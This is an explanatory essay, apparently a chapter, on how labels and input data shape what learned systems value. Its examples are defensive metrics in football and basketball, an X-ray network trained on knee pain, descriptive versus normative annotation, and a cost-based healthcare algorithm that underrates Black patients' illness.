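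Suppose two defenders each face an attack with a 0.06 chance of producing a goal. The first makes a tackle, which lowers the opponents' chance of scoring to 0.01 and raises the chance for the tackler's own team from 0.01 to 0.02, so the tackle is worth 0.06. The second moves to block a dangerous pass before it is made, so the player on the ball passes back to a teammate instead, and the opponents' chance again falls to 0.01. The only new row in the data is the backward pass, which belongs to the attacker and gets a negative value. The second defender has no row for that moment, so the rating formula gives that defender no credit.

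An event model's estimates may not show that the danger fell. The model estimates the chance of a goal from the ball's recent movements, without data on where the other players are standing. Its estimate before the backward pass is therefore an average over similar attacks, some with the passing lane open and some with it closed. Decroos and colleagues acknowledge that VAEP values only actions on the ball, while defending often depends on positioning and anticipation.

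Closing the lane, however, changed what the attacker did and therefore the list of events, so it is not strictly an omitted attribute. Over a season, a team with good defenders will face fewer dangerous passes and shots, and event data record this. An individual defender's contribution is much harder to identify. Analysts can compare how opponents attack with and without a particular defender on the pitch, but the result also depends on ten teammates and cannot show which moments mattered.

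### Shots that nobody takes

Basketball analysts had the same difficulty with blocks. The official statistics count a block whenever a defender stops a shot in flight, but they don't count the times a defender near the basket makes opponents miss or discourages them from shooting.

The NBA had camera systems in 15 arenas by the 2012–13 season and in all 29 the next. Grantland's *CourtVision*, a column by the geographer Kirk Goldsberry, used the early data to assess Roy Hibbert of the Indiana Pacers, who averaged 2.5 blocks a game. Goldsberry looked at thousands of close-range shots taken with a tall defender nearby. Opponents made 48% of these shots on average but only 38% when the defender was Hibbert. If Hibbert faced ten such shots in a game, opponents would make one fewer than average, and some of their misses would not be blocks.

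Goldsberry and Weiss's *The Dwight Effect* presented two case studies of defence near the basket. The title refers to Dwight Howard, whose presence discouraged opponents from shooting there at all. The Brooklyn Game's *Brook Lopez and "The Dwight Effect"* reports that opponents took more mid-range shots, the least productive in the game, against Howard than against anyone else. Howard's block rate fell because opponents stayed away from the basket, but the team defended as well as before with him on the court.

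The Brooklyn Game applied the distinction to Brook Lopez, a centre for the Brooklyn Nets who was blocking a larger share of shots than ever before. When Lopez was playing, opponents made 52.7% of their shots from within eight feet, compared with a league average of 54.9%. But they took 44.1% of their shots from that range, compared with an average of 42.5%. Multiplying the two figures gives about 23 close-range baskets per 100 shots for both Lopez and an average centre. Opponents' lower accuracy was offset by their more frequent close-range attempts, and the block count reflected only the lower accuracy.

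In *Characterizing the Spatial Structure of Defensive Skill in Professional Basketball*, Franks, Miller and colleagues (2015) separated the two effects for the whole league. The cameras recorded where all ten players were, but not which defender was guarding which attacker, so the researchers had to infer the matchups. They assumed that a defender usually stands at a weighted average of the positions of the attacker, the ball and the basket. Fitting the weights to real possessions gave 0.62, 0.11 and 0.27, which puts the defender about 70% of the way from the basket to the attacker, leaning slightly towards the ball. The model also assumes that defenders rarely change opponents from one instant to the next, which keeps it from switching assignments whenever two players cross.

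Using the pairings, Franks and colleagues fitted two more models to the 2013–14 season. One predicts who will shoot and from which of five areas, or whether the possession will end without a shot. The other predicts whether the shot will go in. Both models estimate a separate effect for each defender in each area. Among 167 defenders, Hibbert ranked 1st and 4th at lowering the accuracy of shots in the two areas nearest the basket, but 161st in both at lowering their frequency. Howard ranked 50th and 117th for accuracy, but 11th and 2nd for frequency.

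The effects are changes in log-odds. Hibbert's effect on accuracy right beside the basket was −0.618, which multiplies the odds of a basket by about 0.54, so a shot that would have a 60% chance against an average defender would have a 45% chance against him. Including defenders in the models improved predictions for possessions the researchers had held back, but only by about 1% on their statistical measure. The shooter and the shot's location still explain much more than the defender does.

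Some of what the models attribute to a player may result from coaching. In *Department of Defense*, his Grantland article on the same research, Goldsberry asks whether the Pacers deliberately steered opponents towards Hibbert. Hibbert contested 41.9% of opponents' shots, the highest rate among tall players, and the team's substitute centre, Ian Mahinmi, came third. Their teammate David West had the lowest rate of the group. One would expect this pattern if the team planned to send shooters towards its centre, and Hibbert's poor ranking for shot frequency would then partly reflect the coach's instructions.

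### What positions add in football

Virgil van Dijk came second in the 2019 vote for the Ballon d'Or, the most prestigious individual award in men's football, largely for his defending. *Blame is easier than praise* (Bischofberger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that his event counts for the corresponding league season put him in the 11th percentile of comparable players for tackles and blocks, and the 19th for interceptions.

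A system called DEFCON tries to give such defenders a value. In *Better Prevent than Tackle*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) built it from event and tracking data for 564 matches in the Eredivisie, the top Dutch league. They trained it on the 2023–24 season and tested it on the next.

DEFCON begins with the attacking team's expected possession value (EPV), which is its chance of scoring soon minus its chance of conceding soon. At each action on the ball, the player can pass to any teammate, dribble or shoot. For each option, DEFCON estimates how likely the player is to choose it, how likely it is to succeed, and what the position would be worth after success or failure. The EPV is the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities. If the EPV falls after the action, the defending team gains the same amount.

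The system then divides this gain among the defenders. It measures a defender's responsibility for an option as the probability that this defender would get the ball if the attempt failed. In one example, an attacking team with an EPV of 0.0032 loses the ball to an interception, after which the other team's EPV is 0.0158, so the defending team has gained 0.0190. The pass originally had a 54.8% chance of success, so DEFCON gives 54.8% of the gain to the player who intercepted it. The remaining 45.2% is divided among all the defenders according to their responsibility, because their positions had already made the pass difficult. The interceptor receives 0.012 in total, and a well-placed teammate who never touched the ball receives 0.004.

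Kim and colleagues sort the credits into four categories.

| Category | When a defender receives it |
|---|---|
| Intercept | The defender wins the ball or blocks a shot |
| Disturb | An attack fails, and the defender's position had made failure more likely |
| Deter | The attacker completes a less valuable action because defenders had made the better options difficult |
| Concede (a penalty) | The attacking team raises its chance of scoring |

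The deter category covers the defender in the closed passing lane. Suppose the attacking team has an EPV of 0.020, and its only threatening option is a pass to the striker. A centre-back stands in the way, so the player on the ball passes backwards and the EPV drops to 0.012. If the centre-back has 60% of the responsibility for the pass to the striker, the deter credit is 60% of the 0.008 drop, or 0.0048, whereas VAEP would give the centre-back no credit.

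Even so, a defender gets this credit only if EPV falls. If the defender closed the lane long before the attacker received the ball, the starting EPV would already be lower, and the backward pass would change it little. This early prevention would show up mainly as a small penalty for conceding.

There are no labels for how well a player defended, so Kim and colleagues compared the credits with players' market values on the website Transfermarkt. Among 46 centre-backs who played regularly, the correlation was 0.56 for total credit and 0.75 for the concede category, so expensive players tended to have smaller penalties. For interceptions, tackles and blocks it was −0.60, so the centre-backs who won the ball most often tended to be cheap. Kim and colleagues attribute this to defenders on weak teams facing more attacks and so having more chances to intervene.

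Team strength could also explain part of the positive result. A centre-back at a strong club is likely to have a high market value anyway, and he faces fewer attacks, which keeps his penalties per 90 minutes low. Half of the ten centre-backs with the smallest penalties played for Ajax, PSV or Feyenoord, traditionally the three strongest Dutch clubs. The comparison also did not test the disturb and deter categories separately, so it offers no direct evidence that the deter credit identifies players who are good at deterrence.

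Bischofberger and colleagues applied a simpler method to a more varied set of matches: 64 from the 2022 men's World Cup, 116 from the top German women's league and 336 from the German men's third division. They divided the pitch into a grid of 192 cells, each with an estimated chance that a team with the ball there will soon score. A completed pass into a more dangerous cell counts against defenders who were within five metres of the passer, the receiver or the line between them, and the closest defenders take the most blame. If a pass moves the ball to a less dangerous cell, the defenders near the passer share the credit.

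Under this rule, a defender who had wandered away from where the pass went would escape blame. The researchers therefore built a second version based on roles. For each combination of passer's, receiver's and defender's roles, they calculated how involved the defender usually is. When a left back passes to a left winger, for instance, the opposing right winger is usually the most involved defender. The second version assigns each defender the usual level of involvement for that combination of roles, regardless of where the defender is.

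Bischofberger and colleagues compared the measures with market values and with the "defensive awareness" ratings in the FIFA video games, which draw on a network of scouts. Averaged over the three competitions, the new measures beat the best of the traditional counts by about one standard deviation, and blame for dangerous passes did better than credit for preventing them. In the third division, though, the new measures were only marginally better than a simple count of interceptions. Bischofberger and colleagues suggest that players there are harder to tell apart because they are closer in ability. Another possible reason is that the teams are closer in strength, which would shrink the new measures' advantage if team strength accounts for some of their success elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that team strength is an important confounder.

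### What a list of actions can still do

Event counts can identify good defenders when their main skill is one that coders record. N'Golo Kanté made the most tackles in the Premier League in 2015–16, when he won the title with Leicester City, and he won it again with Chelsea a year later. Van Dijk's low counts and Kanté's high ones reflect different ways of defending, and the event categories fit only Kanté's.

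More elaborate uses of event data can also find undervalued players. Among young players in the French, Dutch and Belgian leagues in 2017–18, VAEP ranked Mason Mount second, behind a winger worth €25 million. Mount's market value in early 2019 was €4 million, and he later became a regular for Chelsea and England. The ranking of established Premier League players also looked sensible, but its top ten contained only midfielders and forwards.

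A provider can add a missing category. StatsBomb introduced a "pressure" event, which coders enter when a player closes down an opponent who has the ball or is about to receive it. In basketball, Sports Info Solutions' *What Do We See When We Scrutinize NBA Defense More Closely?* describes a company whose analysts chart plays outside the official statistics, such as discouraging an opponent from attacking the basket. Such additions record some of the defensive actions that were missing from the data.

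Event labels for defending off the ball have limits. The pressure event covers only the area around the ball, so it misses a defender who closes a lane 30 metres away. A converter to SPADL has to drop pressure events, because SPADL accepts only actions on the ball. A coder who enters "discouraged an attack" has to judge what the attacker would otherwise have done, which is harder to agree on than whether a hand touched the ball. Past seasons have no such labels unless someone watches the matches again to add them.

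Deriving events from positions is easier than the reverse. Vidal-Codina and colleagues wrote a program that detects events in tracking data using fixed rules, without any learning. A player has the ball when it is within a set distance, and gains possession if the ball also changes speed or direction there. When the ball moves from one player to another, further rules classify the event as a pass, a cross, a shot or an interception. The program identifies how play restarts from where the players are standing. If one player is on the goal line, one opponent is at the penalty mark and everyone else is outside the area, the next event is a penalty kick. In most categories, the program detected at least 90% of the events that human coders had entered. Human coders differ among themselves by 10–15%, so a program could hardly match any one coder much better.

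So most of an event list is a summary of the positions, and the positions cannot be reconstructed from it. But event data also include some information that tracking data lack. The program used only points on a flat map, which did not include the ball's height or the players' limbs. Vidal-Codina and colleagues say that detecting tackles, aerial duels and dribbles may require more data. Flat positions also do not show whether a player used head or foot.

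### What tracking leaves out

Neither record includes a player's intent. When an opponent intercepts a pass, the data show who got the ball but not who it was meant for. Kim and colleagues assume it was meant for the teammate who best fits the ball's end point and direction, and Bischofberger and colleagues use a similar rule. These are reasonable guesses, but DEFCON then uses them as training labels for which option a player chose. If the passer badly misjudged the direction, the label will be the wrong teammate.

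The data also do not show what a coach told a defender to do. In a 2013 game, Kawhi Leonard was left open and scored after James Harden of the Houston Rockets ran into a screen, in which one attacker stands in a defender's way to free another. The model from Franks and colleagues treated Harden as Leonard's defender. This is probably right, but on some teams the defenders exchange opponents at a screen, and in that case a teammate would have been at fault. Grantland notes that without knowing a team's principles, it is very difficult to know what a defender was supposed to do.

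Almost eight years after every NBA arena had cameras, The Ringer (2021) surveyed more than a dozen current and former team analysts and other experts, and judged that neither public nor private statistics measured defense adequately, despite millions of extra data points. Daryl Morey, who ran the Philadelphia 76ers' basketball operations, told the site that "no one has mastered how to analyze defense".

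### Missing input and missing objective

An attribute can be missing from a learned system's input or from its objective. If it is missing from the input, the system lacks information that would help it predict the outcomes in its training labels. If it is missing from the objective, the labels do not depend on the attribute, so better information about it would not change what the system rewards.

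The event list had no category for a closed passing lane, which mainly restricted the system's input. VAEP and DEFCON have very similar objectives, since both learn from whether a goal follows within about ten actions. A closed lane makes a goal less likely, so its effect was already present in the labels. Once Kim and colleagues supplied player positions, DEFCON could give the defender some value without anyone labeling closed lanes.

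The customer-service agent from the first section has the opposite problem. It already receives every word Mei Davis says, but its reward does not depend on kindness, so a more detailed transcript would change nothing.

In football, too, labels can omit objectives. Suppose a defender pulls out of a tackle that could break an opponent's leg. Cameras would capture the movement, but a model trained on goals would account only for the attacker keeping the ball, and would probably rate the decision as a mistake. The ten-action window also excludes delayed effects. A forward who spends the first half chasing defenders may tire them enough to produce a goal an hour later. Researchers could extend the window, but each label would then reflect many more unrelated actions.

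Tracking models can use player positions to estimate outcomes in more detail, but they still depend on event data for their labels. DEFCON learns from what the player on the ball did, whether the pass succeeded, whether someone blocked the shot, which defender got the ball and whether a goal followed. People enter these events by hand, about 1,400 actions on the ball per match, and the researchers then line them up with the positions.

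Labels also exist only for actions that players took. To value a pass that a defender prevented, DEFCON has to generalise from similar passes that players attempted, which were probably the ones that looked most promising. The problem is worse for shots, because players seldom shoot when they expect a block. Kim and colleagues dealt with this by taking 3,773 passes from dangerous positions with a defender in the way and labelling them as blocked shots, so the model's estimates of what would have happened depend partly on shots that never took place.

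When labels are scarce, extra input may not help much. Only 1.6% of the passes and dribbles in the DEFCON data led to a goal soon afterwards. Kim and colleagues tried predicting these goals with their network, which takes in all the players, and with simpler models that used only the features of the player on the ball and the intended receiver. The simpler models were slightly better at distinguishing actions that led to goals from those that did not. The network was clearly useful for predicting whether a pass would succeed, a task for which every pass provides a label.

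Goals belong to teams, so even with player positions, the labels do not determine how to divide credit among the players. DEFCON divides it using rules that its designers wrote. Different rules with the same team totals would fit the goals equally well, for the same reason that no objective can separate behaviours with identical labels.

The choice of how to assign blame can reverse a player's ranking. Kylian Mbappé did little defending for France at the 2022 World Cup. When Bischofberger and colleagues assigned blame by distance from the pass, he ranked as the third-best defending winger in the tournament because he was rarely close enough to be blamed. When they assigned it by role, he ranked third worst.

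## Experiments that put different questions to the same images and texts

When football researchers switched from event data to tracking data, they changed both their models' inputs and how the models assigned value. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers can label the same set of X-rays, photographs or comments under two schemas, then compare the labels or the models trained on them.

### Two labels for the same knee

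Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee, a gradual breakdown of the joint, on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no visible disease) to 4 (severe damage). Doctors developed the scale decades ago in white British populations. The grade predicts pain poorly. Many people with badly damaged joints feel little pain, while others with almost normal X-rays are in severe pain.

In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Grote and Keeling (2022) note in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* that the cause could lie within the knee or outside it, for instance in stress or physically demanding work. The cause affects treatment, because surgery can repair a joint but cannot relieve stress. Grote and Keeling discuss an experiment in which Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested whether X-rays show sources of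 pain that the grade leaves out.

Pierson and colleagues used data on 4,172 patients who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each knee at each visit counted as one observation, for a total of 36,369. Every observation included an X-ray, a radiologist's grade and a pain score from 0 (worst) to 100 (none), based on the patient's answers about activities such as straightening the knee. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-rays of 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295.

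The network's only input is the image, so it cannot learn about causes of pain that leave no trace in it. Suppose three patients' knees look identical on an X-ray, but the patients report scores of 90, 80 and 40. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 70, whatever made the third patient's pain worse. A cause such as stress can change the prediction only if it tends to accompany something visible in the image.

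Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among patients with the same prediction from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network accounted for 43%. The network also accounted for more of the gaps by income and education than the grade did.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share the grade accounts for | Share the pain-trained network accounts for |
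|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

The network's score can take any value, whereas the grade has only five levels, so the network might have done better just by drawing finer distinctions. To check, Pierson and colleagues sorted its scores into five bins of the same sizes as the five grades. If 1,000 knees had grade 4, for example, the 1,000 knees with the worst predicted pain went into the top bin. The binned score explained 15% of the variation in pain, compared with 16% for the full score and 10% for the grade. It accounted for 4.5 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, and the full score accounted for 4.7 times as much.

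The score's finer scale therefore explains very little of the improvement. The binned score and the grade had the same number of levels and the same number of knees at each level, but they agreed on only 49% of knees. Each separates some knees that the other groups together, so neither is a coarser version of the other.

Other measures designed by experts accounted for no more of the racial gap than the grade did. A separate grade for joint narrowing accounted for 6%. About a fifth of the observations also had MRI scans, which show far more of the joint than X-rays do. In that group, a summary of radiologists' MRI scores accounted for 2% of the gap, and the X-ray network accounted for 52%.

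### What the network might have picked up

A network could predict pain partly by recognising a patient's race. This is a realistic concern because *Reading Race* (2021) reports that a model could identify Black patients from X-rays of limbs with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Black patients report more pain on average, so a network that recognised race could improve its pain predictions without detecting anything wrong with the knee.

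Pierson and colleagues found that this could not explain most of their result. A one-point difference in predicted pain corresponded to a 0.94-point difference in reported pain, and to a 0.83-point difference after they adjusted for race, income and education. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients alone, where recognising race would not help.

Together, the grade and 18 other features that radiologists record explained 73% of the variation in the network's scores. Adjusting for all of them did not weaken the link between the scores and reported pain, so the network was using something outside the radiologists' categories, which the researchers could not identify.

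The improvement came partly from the new label and partly from including Black patients in the training data. When Pierson and colleagues removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for equally large training sets that included them.

The training also kept part of the old schema. The network's main objective was to predict pain, but it also had to predict the grade and the 18 other features, because the researchers wanted to steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained a network on patients' pain scores from the same data source without those extra targets. It explained 14% of the variation in pain, so most of the predictive power does not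 seem to depend on the radiologists' features.

Hill and colleagues also looked at knees whose grade did not match their pain. Of 3,668 test knees with grade 0, 710 were painful, and a model trained to detect pain beyond a threshold identified 56% of these. But it also raised many false alarms. With a slightly different threshold, it identified 62% of all painful knees and wrongly flagged 39% of the others. It did much worse on badly damaged knees that hurt little, identifying 13 of 88.

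All these models leave most of the variation in pain unexplained. Some of it has causes that an X-ray cannot show, and some is measurement error. According to Hill and colleagues, a patient's score has to change by at least 20 points before anyone can be confident that the pain itself has changed.

Grote and Keeling object that Pierson and colleagues assume, without giving a causal explanation, that the extra pain comes from inside the knee. Years of heavy work, for example, might leave visible marks on a joint and also cause pain by another route. This objection barely affects the claim about schemas, which requires only that the X-rays contain information about pain that the grade omits. But it matters a great deal for treatment, because joint replacement would help patients only if it removed the cause of their pain. Pierson and colleagues calculated that replacing the grade with the network's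 score would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for joint replacement from 11% to 22%, with the same number of knees classed as severe overall.

The evidence from other populations is indirect. Pierson and colleagues trained the network on four of their five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, it accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the grade. Two later studies used records from Emory University's hospitals. *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction* (Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) predicted pain on a scale of 0 to 10 from 33,138 knee images, with an average error of about two points. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) sorted 20,030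 patients into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. Black patients made up 54% of the group whose pain was out of proportion to the grade, and about 30% of each of the other two.

The Emory records therefore contain the same mismatch between grade and pain, and the X-rays in them predict pain to some extent. Neither study measured how much of the racial gap a pain-trained model accounts for, so neither confirms or contradicts the 43% figure.

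### Asking about a feature and asking about a rule

Pain and the Kellgren-Lawrence grade are plainly different, so they unsurprisingly produce different models, but a smaller change of question can matter too. If a dress code forbids short skirts, "Is this skirt short?" and "Does this outfit break the dress code?" ought to get the same answer. Answers about a feature are called descriptive labels, and answers about a rule are called normative labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether the two kinds of label agree.

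They wrote four fictional rules, each with three forbidden features, and chose 2,000 images or comments for each rule.

| Setting | An item breaks the rule if it has any of these features |
|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
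| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion; threats; obscene language |

Twenty people recruited online labelled each item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, people said whether each of the three features was present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a yes to any of them as a violation. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

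People who judged the rule directly found fewer violations in all four settings. The average share of annotators whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the descriptive condition for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The share of individual items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals, and was 63% among meals on which the descriptive annotators had disagreed.

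The labels may have differed because people who read the rule knew more about the situation. An outfit might seem more revealing in an office than at a party. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore also told some people the purpose of the descriptive questions, such as whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their labels still differed from the normative ones. The added context made no significant difference to the descriptive labels for meals and dogs. For comments, it increased the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.

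The researchers also tried asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke the rule, and asking about the features before the judgement instead of after. Neither change made a significant difference on the samples they tested.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they apply a rule. Wrongly finding a violation could harm someone, whereas a mistake about a skirt's length only makes the description inaccurate. Suppose an annotator thinks a wrongful accusation is c times as bad as a missed violation, and believes with probability p that the item breaks the rule. The expected loss is (1 − p)c for saying "violation" and p for saying "no violation", so the annotator should say "violation" only if p exceeds c/(1 + c). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful accusation is three times as bad,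 the threshold is 75%, and an annotator who is 60% sure of a violation will let the item pass.

This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not measure how people weighed the two mistakes. Part of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the descriptive answers. If annotators wrongly say yes to each feature 5% of the time, independently, then 14% of harmless items will count as violations, because one wrong yes among the three features is enough. That would not explain why people in the descriptive condition also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. But people in the normative condition marked features to explain a judgement, so anyone who had found no violation had little reason to mark any.

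Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items with normative labels. In all four settings, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from replacing 20 to 40% of the training labels with noise, or from discarding 50 to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the descriptive labels improved it by 2.1%.

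Comparing a changed question with label noise shows the size of the loss, but the two have different effects as data accumulate. Suppose 45% of annotators would say that a meal breaks the rule. If 20% of the answers flip at random, the expected share rises to 47%, and the majority still finds no violation. If a different question raises the share to 60%, the majority finds a violation, and more labels of the same kind only make the model more confident in that verdict.

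This would probably happen less often on ordinary material than in the experiment, because Balagopalan and colleagues selected items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, which made borderline cases common. They also recruited all the annotators from one online marketplace and used invented rules. The direction of the effect may be more general than its size, since models trained on descriptive labels also predicted more violations on a larger existing collection of comments. Developers of deployed moderation classifiers face the same choice between asking annotators about features and asking them about rules, as a later section discusses.

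### Instructions that invite or discourage opinion

Even when annotators answer a single question about the same post, their instructions affect how far they rely on their own views. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave them all the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

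Pairs of annotators who gave their personal feelings agreed 74% of the time, but one answer was much more common than the other, so random answers in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.20 for personal feelings, 0.15 for the short definition and 0.78 for detailed guidelines. Asking annotators to apply criteria therefore raised agreement only when the criteria were detailed.

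Röttger and colleagues call labels "descriptive" when annotators are invited to give their opinions. In the experiment on rules, a descriptive label instead reports whether a feature is present, and hatefulness could be such a feature under either set of instructions.

High agreement shows that annotators are applying the same standard, but not that the standard is good. Suppose that 6 of 20 people personally find a post hateful, and that all six belong to the group it insults. Labels based on personal feelings would record the 30%, and a model could learn to predict it. If the guidelines exclude that kind of insult, all 20 annotators may answer no, and the labels will contain no sign that anyone objected. Siththaranjan and colleagues could detect an unrecorded factor in preference data because it made the labels disagree. Strict guidelines can remove such disagreement along with the careless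 errors they are meant to prevent.

Röttger and colleagues accept both approaches for different purposes. A company enforcing one policy needs consistent labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs labels that show disagreement. They advise against leaving the choice open, because the resulting labels reflect neither a range of opinions nor a single rule.

Detailed guidelines can still produce labels that leave out the detail. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually record their answer without noting which guideline led to it. A threat and a slur may then get the same "hateful" label for different reasons. If a company later changes its rule on slurs, it cannot tell from the labels which items to review.

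*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language. The researchers randomly assigned annotators to the versions and, unlike Röttger and colleagues, who only compared labels, trained a BERT language model on each set of labels. The share of posts labelled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, as did the models' accuracy and predictions. Random assignment makes it unlikely that these differences arose because stricter people happened to use one version.

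Wording can also affect preference data. Developers who train an agent from comparisons of short clips usually assume that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. But a person might reasonably prefer a clip in which the agent collects nothing but moves sensibly towards a larger reward. In one experiment, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question, to test whether this would bring people's choices closer to the assumption behind a chosen learning method. Their choices moved in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some combinations of question and setting.

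The annotators in these experiments were human. A language model that labels data may not give people the same benefit of the doubt or respond to the same changes in wording, so developers would have to repeat the comparisons with the model they plan to use.

### Choosing which label counts as correct

Researchers need a common standard to judge whether one schema produces better models than another. Pierson and colleagues used reported pain, which gave an advantage to the network trained to predict it. Their result is still informative, because training on pain scores would not have helped if the X-rays had contained no information about pain beyond the grade. But it does not show that pain is the best label for deciding who should have surgery. In a study of how patients fared after surgery, the best label might be the grade, the pain score or some combination. A new label can also introduce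 errors, as happened when a health-care algorithm used cost as a proxy for illness.

Balagopalan and colleagues treated people's direct judgements of whether a rule was broken as correct, which makes sense for a system meant to reproduce those judgements. If a forum's owners wanted to remove every comment with obscene language, however borderline, the descriptive labels might be closer to their aim, and the models trained on normative labels would be the mistaken ones.

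Each experiment also covers only a few of the possible schemas. Three yes/no features can occur in eight combinations, and a rule can count each combination as a violation or not, so 256 rules are possible. Balagopalan and colleagues tested one rule in each setting. A rule that required two features, or a higher threshold for calling a dog "large", would have produced fewer violations in the descriptive condition and might have narrowed the gap.

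Finally, comparing two schemas cannot reveal the effect of something neither records. Pierson and colleagues could test the grade against pain only because patients in the original study had reported how much their knees hurt.

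## What algorithms learn from medical codes

Ordinary medical records rarely include a pain score like the one in the knee study, at least in a form a program can use. They do include diagnosis codes for almost every visit, and many health-care algorithms use these codes as their main description of a patient's illness.

### From a visit to a list of codes

The codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a taxonomy that the World Health Organization maintains and many countries adapt. The American version of the tenth edition has about 70,000 diagnosis codes. The first three characters give a category, and later characters add detail. A41, for example, covers most forms of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. A41.9 is the residual code for sepsis with no organism specified.

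In an American hospital, clinicians write notes throughout a patient's stay. After the patient leaves, a trained coder reads the notes and chooses codes under official guidelines, and the hospital sends the codes to the insurer with its bill. Researchers call these records claims data. Billing is the main reason the records are so complete, and it gives hospitals a financial interest in which codes the coder chooses, as the next section discusses.

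Imagine a 68-year-old woman who arrives at a hospital with a cough and fever. A blood test shows that her creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, has doubled. She mentions that her right knee hurts too much to climb stairs, that she lives alone and that she skips diabetes tablets to save money. When she goes home six days later, her doctor writes that she had pneumonia and probable sepsis, which injured her kidneys.

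| In the notes | In the codes |
|---|---|
| Creatinine at twice its usual level | N17.9, acute kidney failure, unspecified (the same code as for a fivefold rise) |
| "Probable" sepsis | A41.9 and R65.20, sepsis and severe sepsis, with no sign of doubt |
| Cough and fever | No separate code, because the guidelines treat them as part of pneumonia |
| Knee pain that keeps her from climbing stairs | M17.11, osteoarthritis of the right knee |
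| Living alone and skipping tablets to save money | Usually nothing, although codes exist for both |

The doctor's doubt disappears because the American guidelines tell hospital coders to record a diagnosis that is still "probable" at discharge as if the patient had it. In an outpatient clinic, the rule is to leave out the uncertain diagnosis and record the symptoms instead. The last row has a different cause, because the schema has the categories but coders seldom use them.

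Unspecified codes can make up a large part of the record. In *Sepsis-coded hospitalisations and associated costs in Australia* (2023), hospital stays with any sepsis code rose from 18.6 to 51.3 per 10,000 people over the study period. Stays coded A41.9 (unspecified sepsis) rose from 7.7 to 26.8 per 10,000, or from about 41% to 52% of the total. The same code may mean that the laboratory could not grow an organism from the patient's blood, which is common, or that it found the organism and nobody wrote it down.

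### Cost as a label for illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

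The algorithm's input was a year of claims data: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs. Its developers excluded race. The label was the patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

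The two findings are consistent because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and working hours, and to distrust of the health system and discrimination within it. An algorithm that predicts spending accurately will reproduce this difference.

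The count of chronic conditions also comes from diagnosis codes, so it could understate illness in patients who see fewer doctors and have fewer chances to receive a diagnosis. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also checked blood tests and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

To measure the effect on the programme, they simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

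They also trained three new algorithms on the same kind of input, changing only the label. One label was avoidable cost, which means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Training label | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
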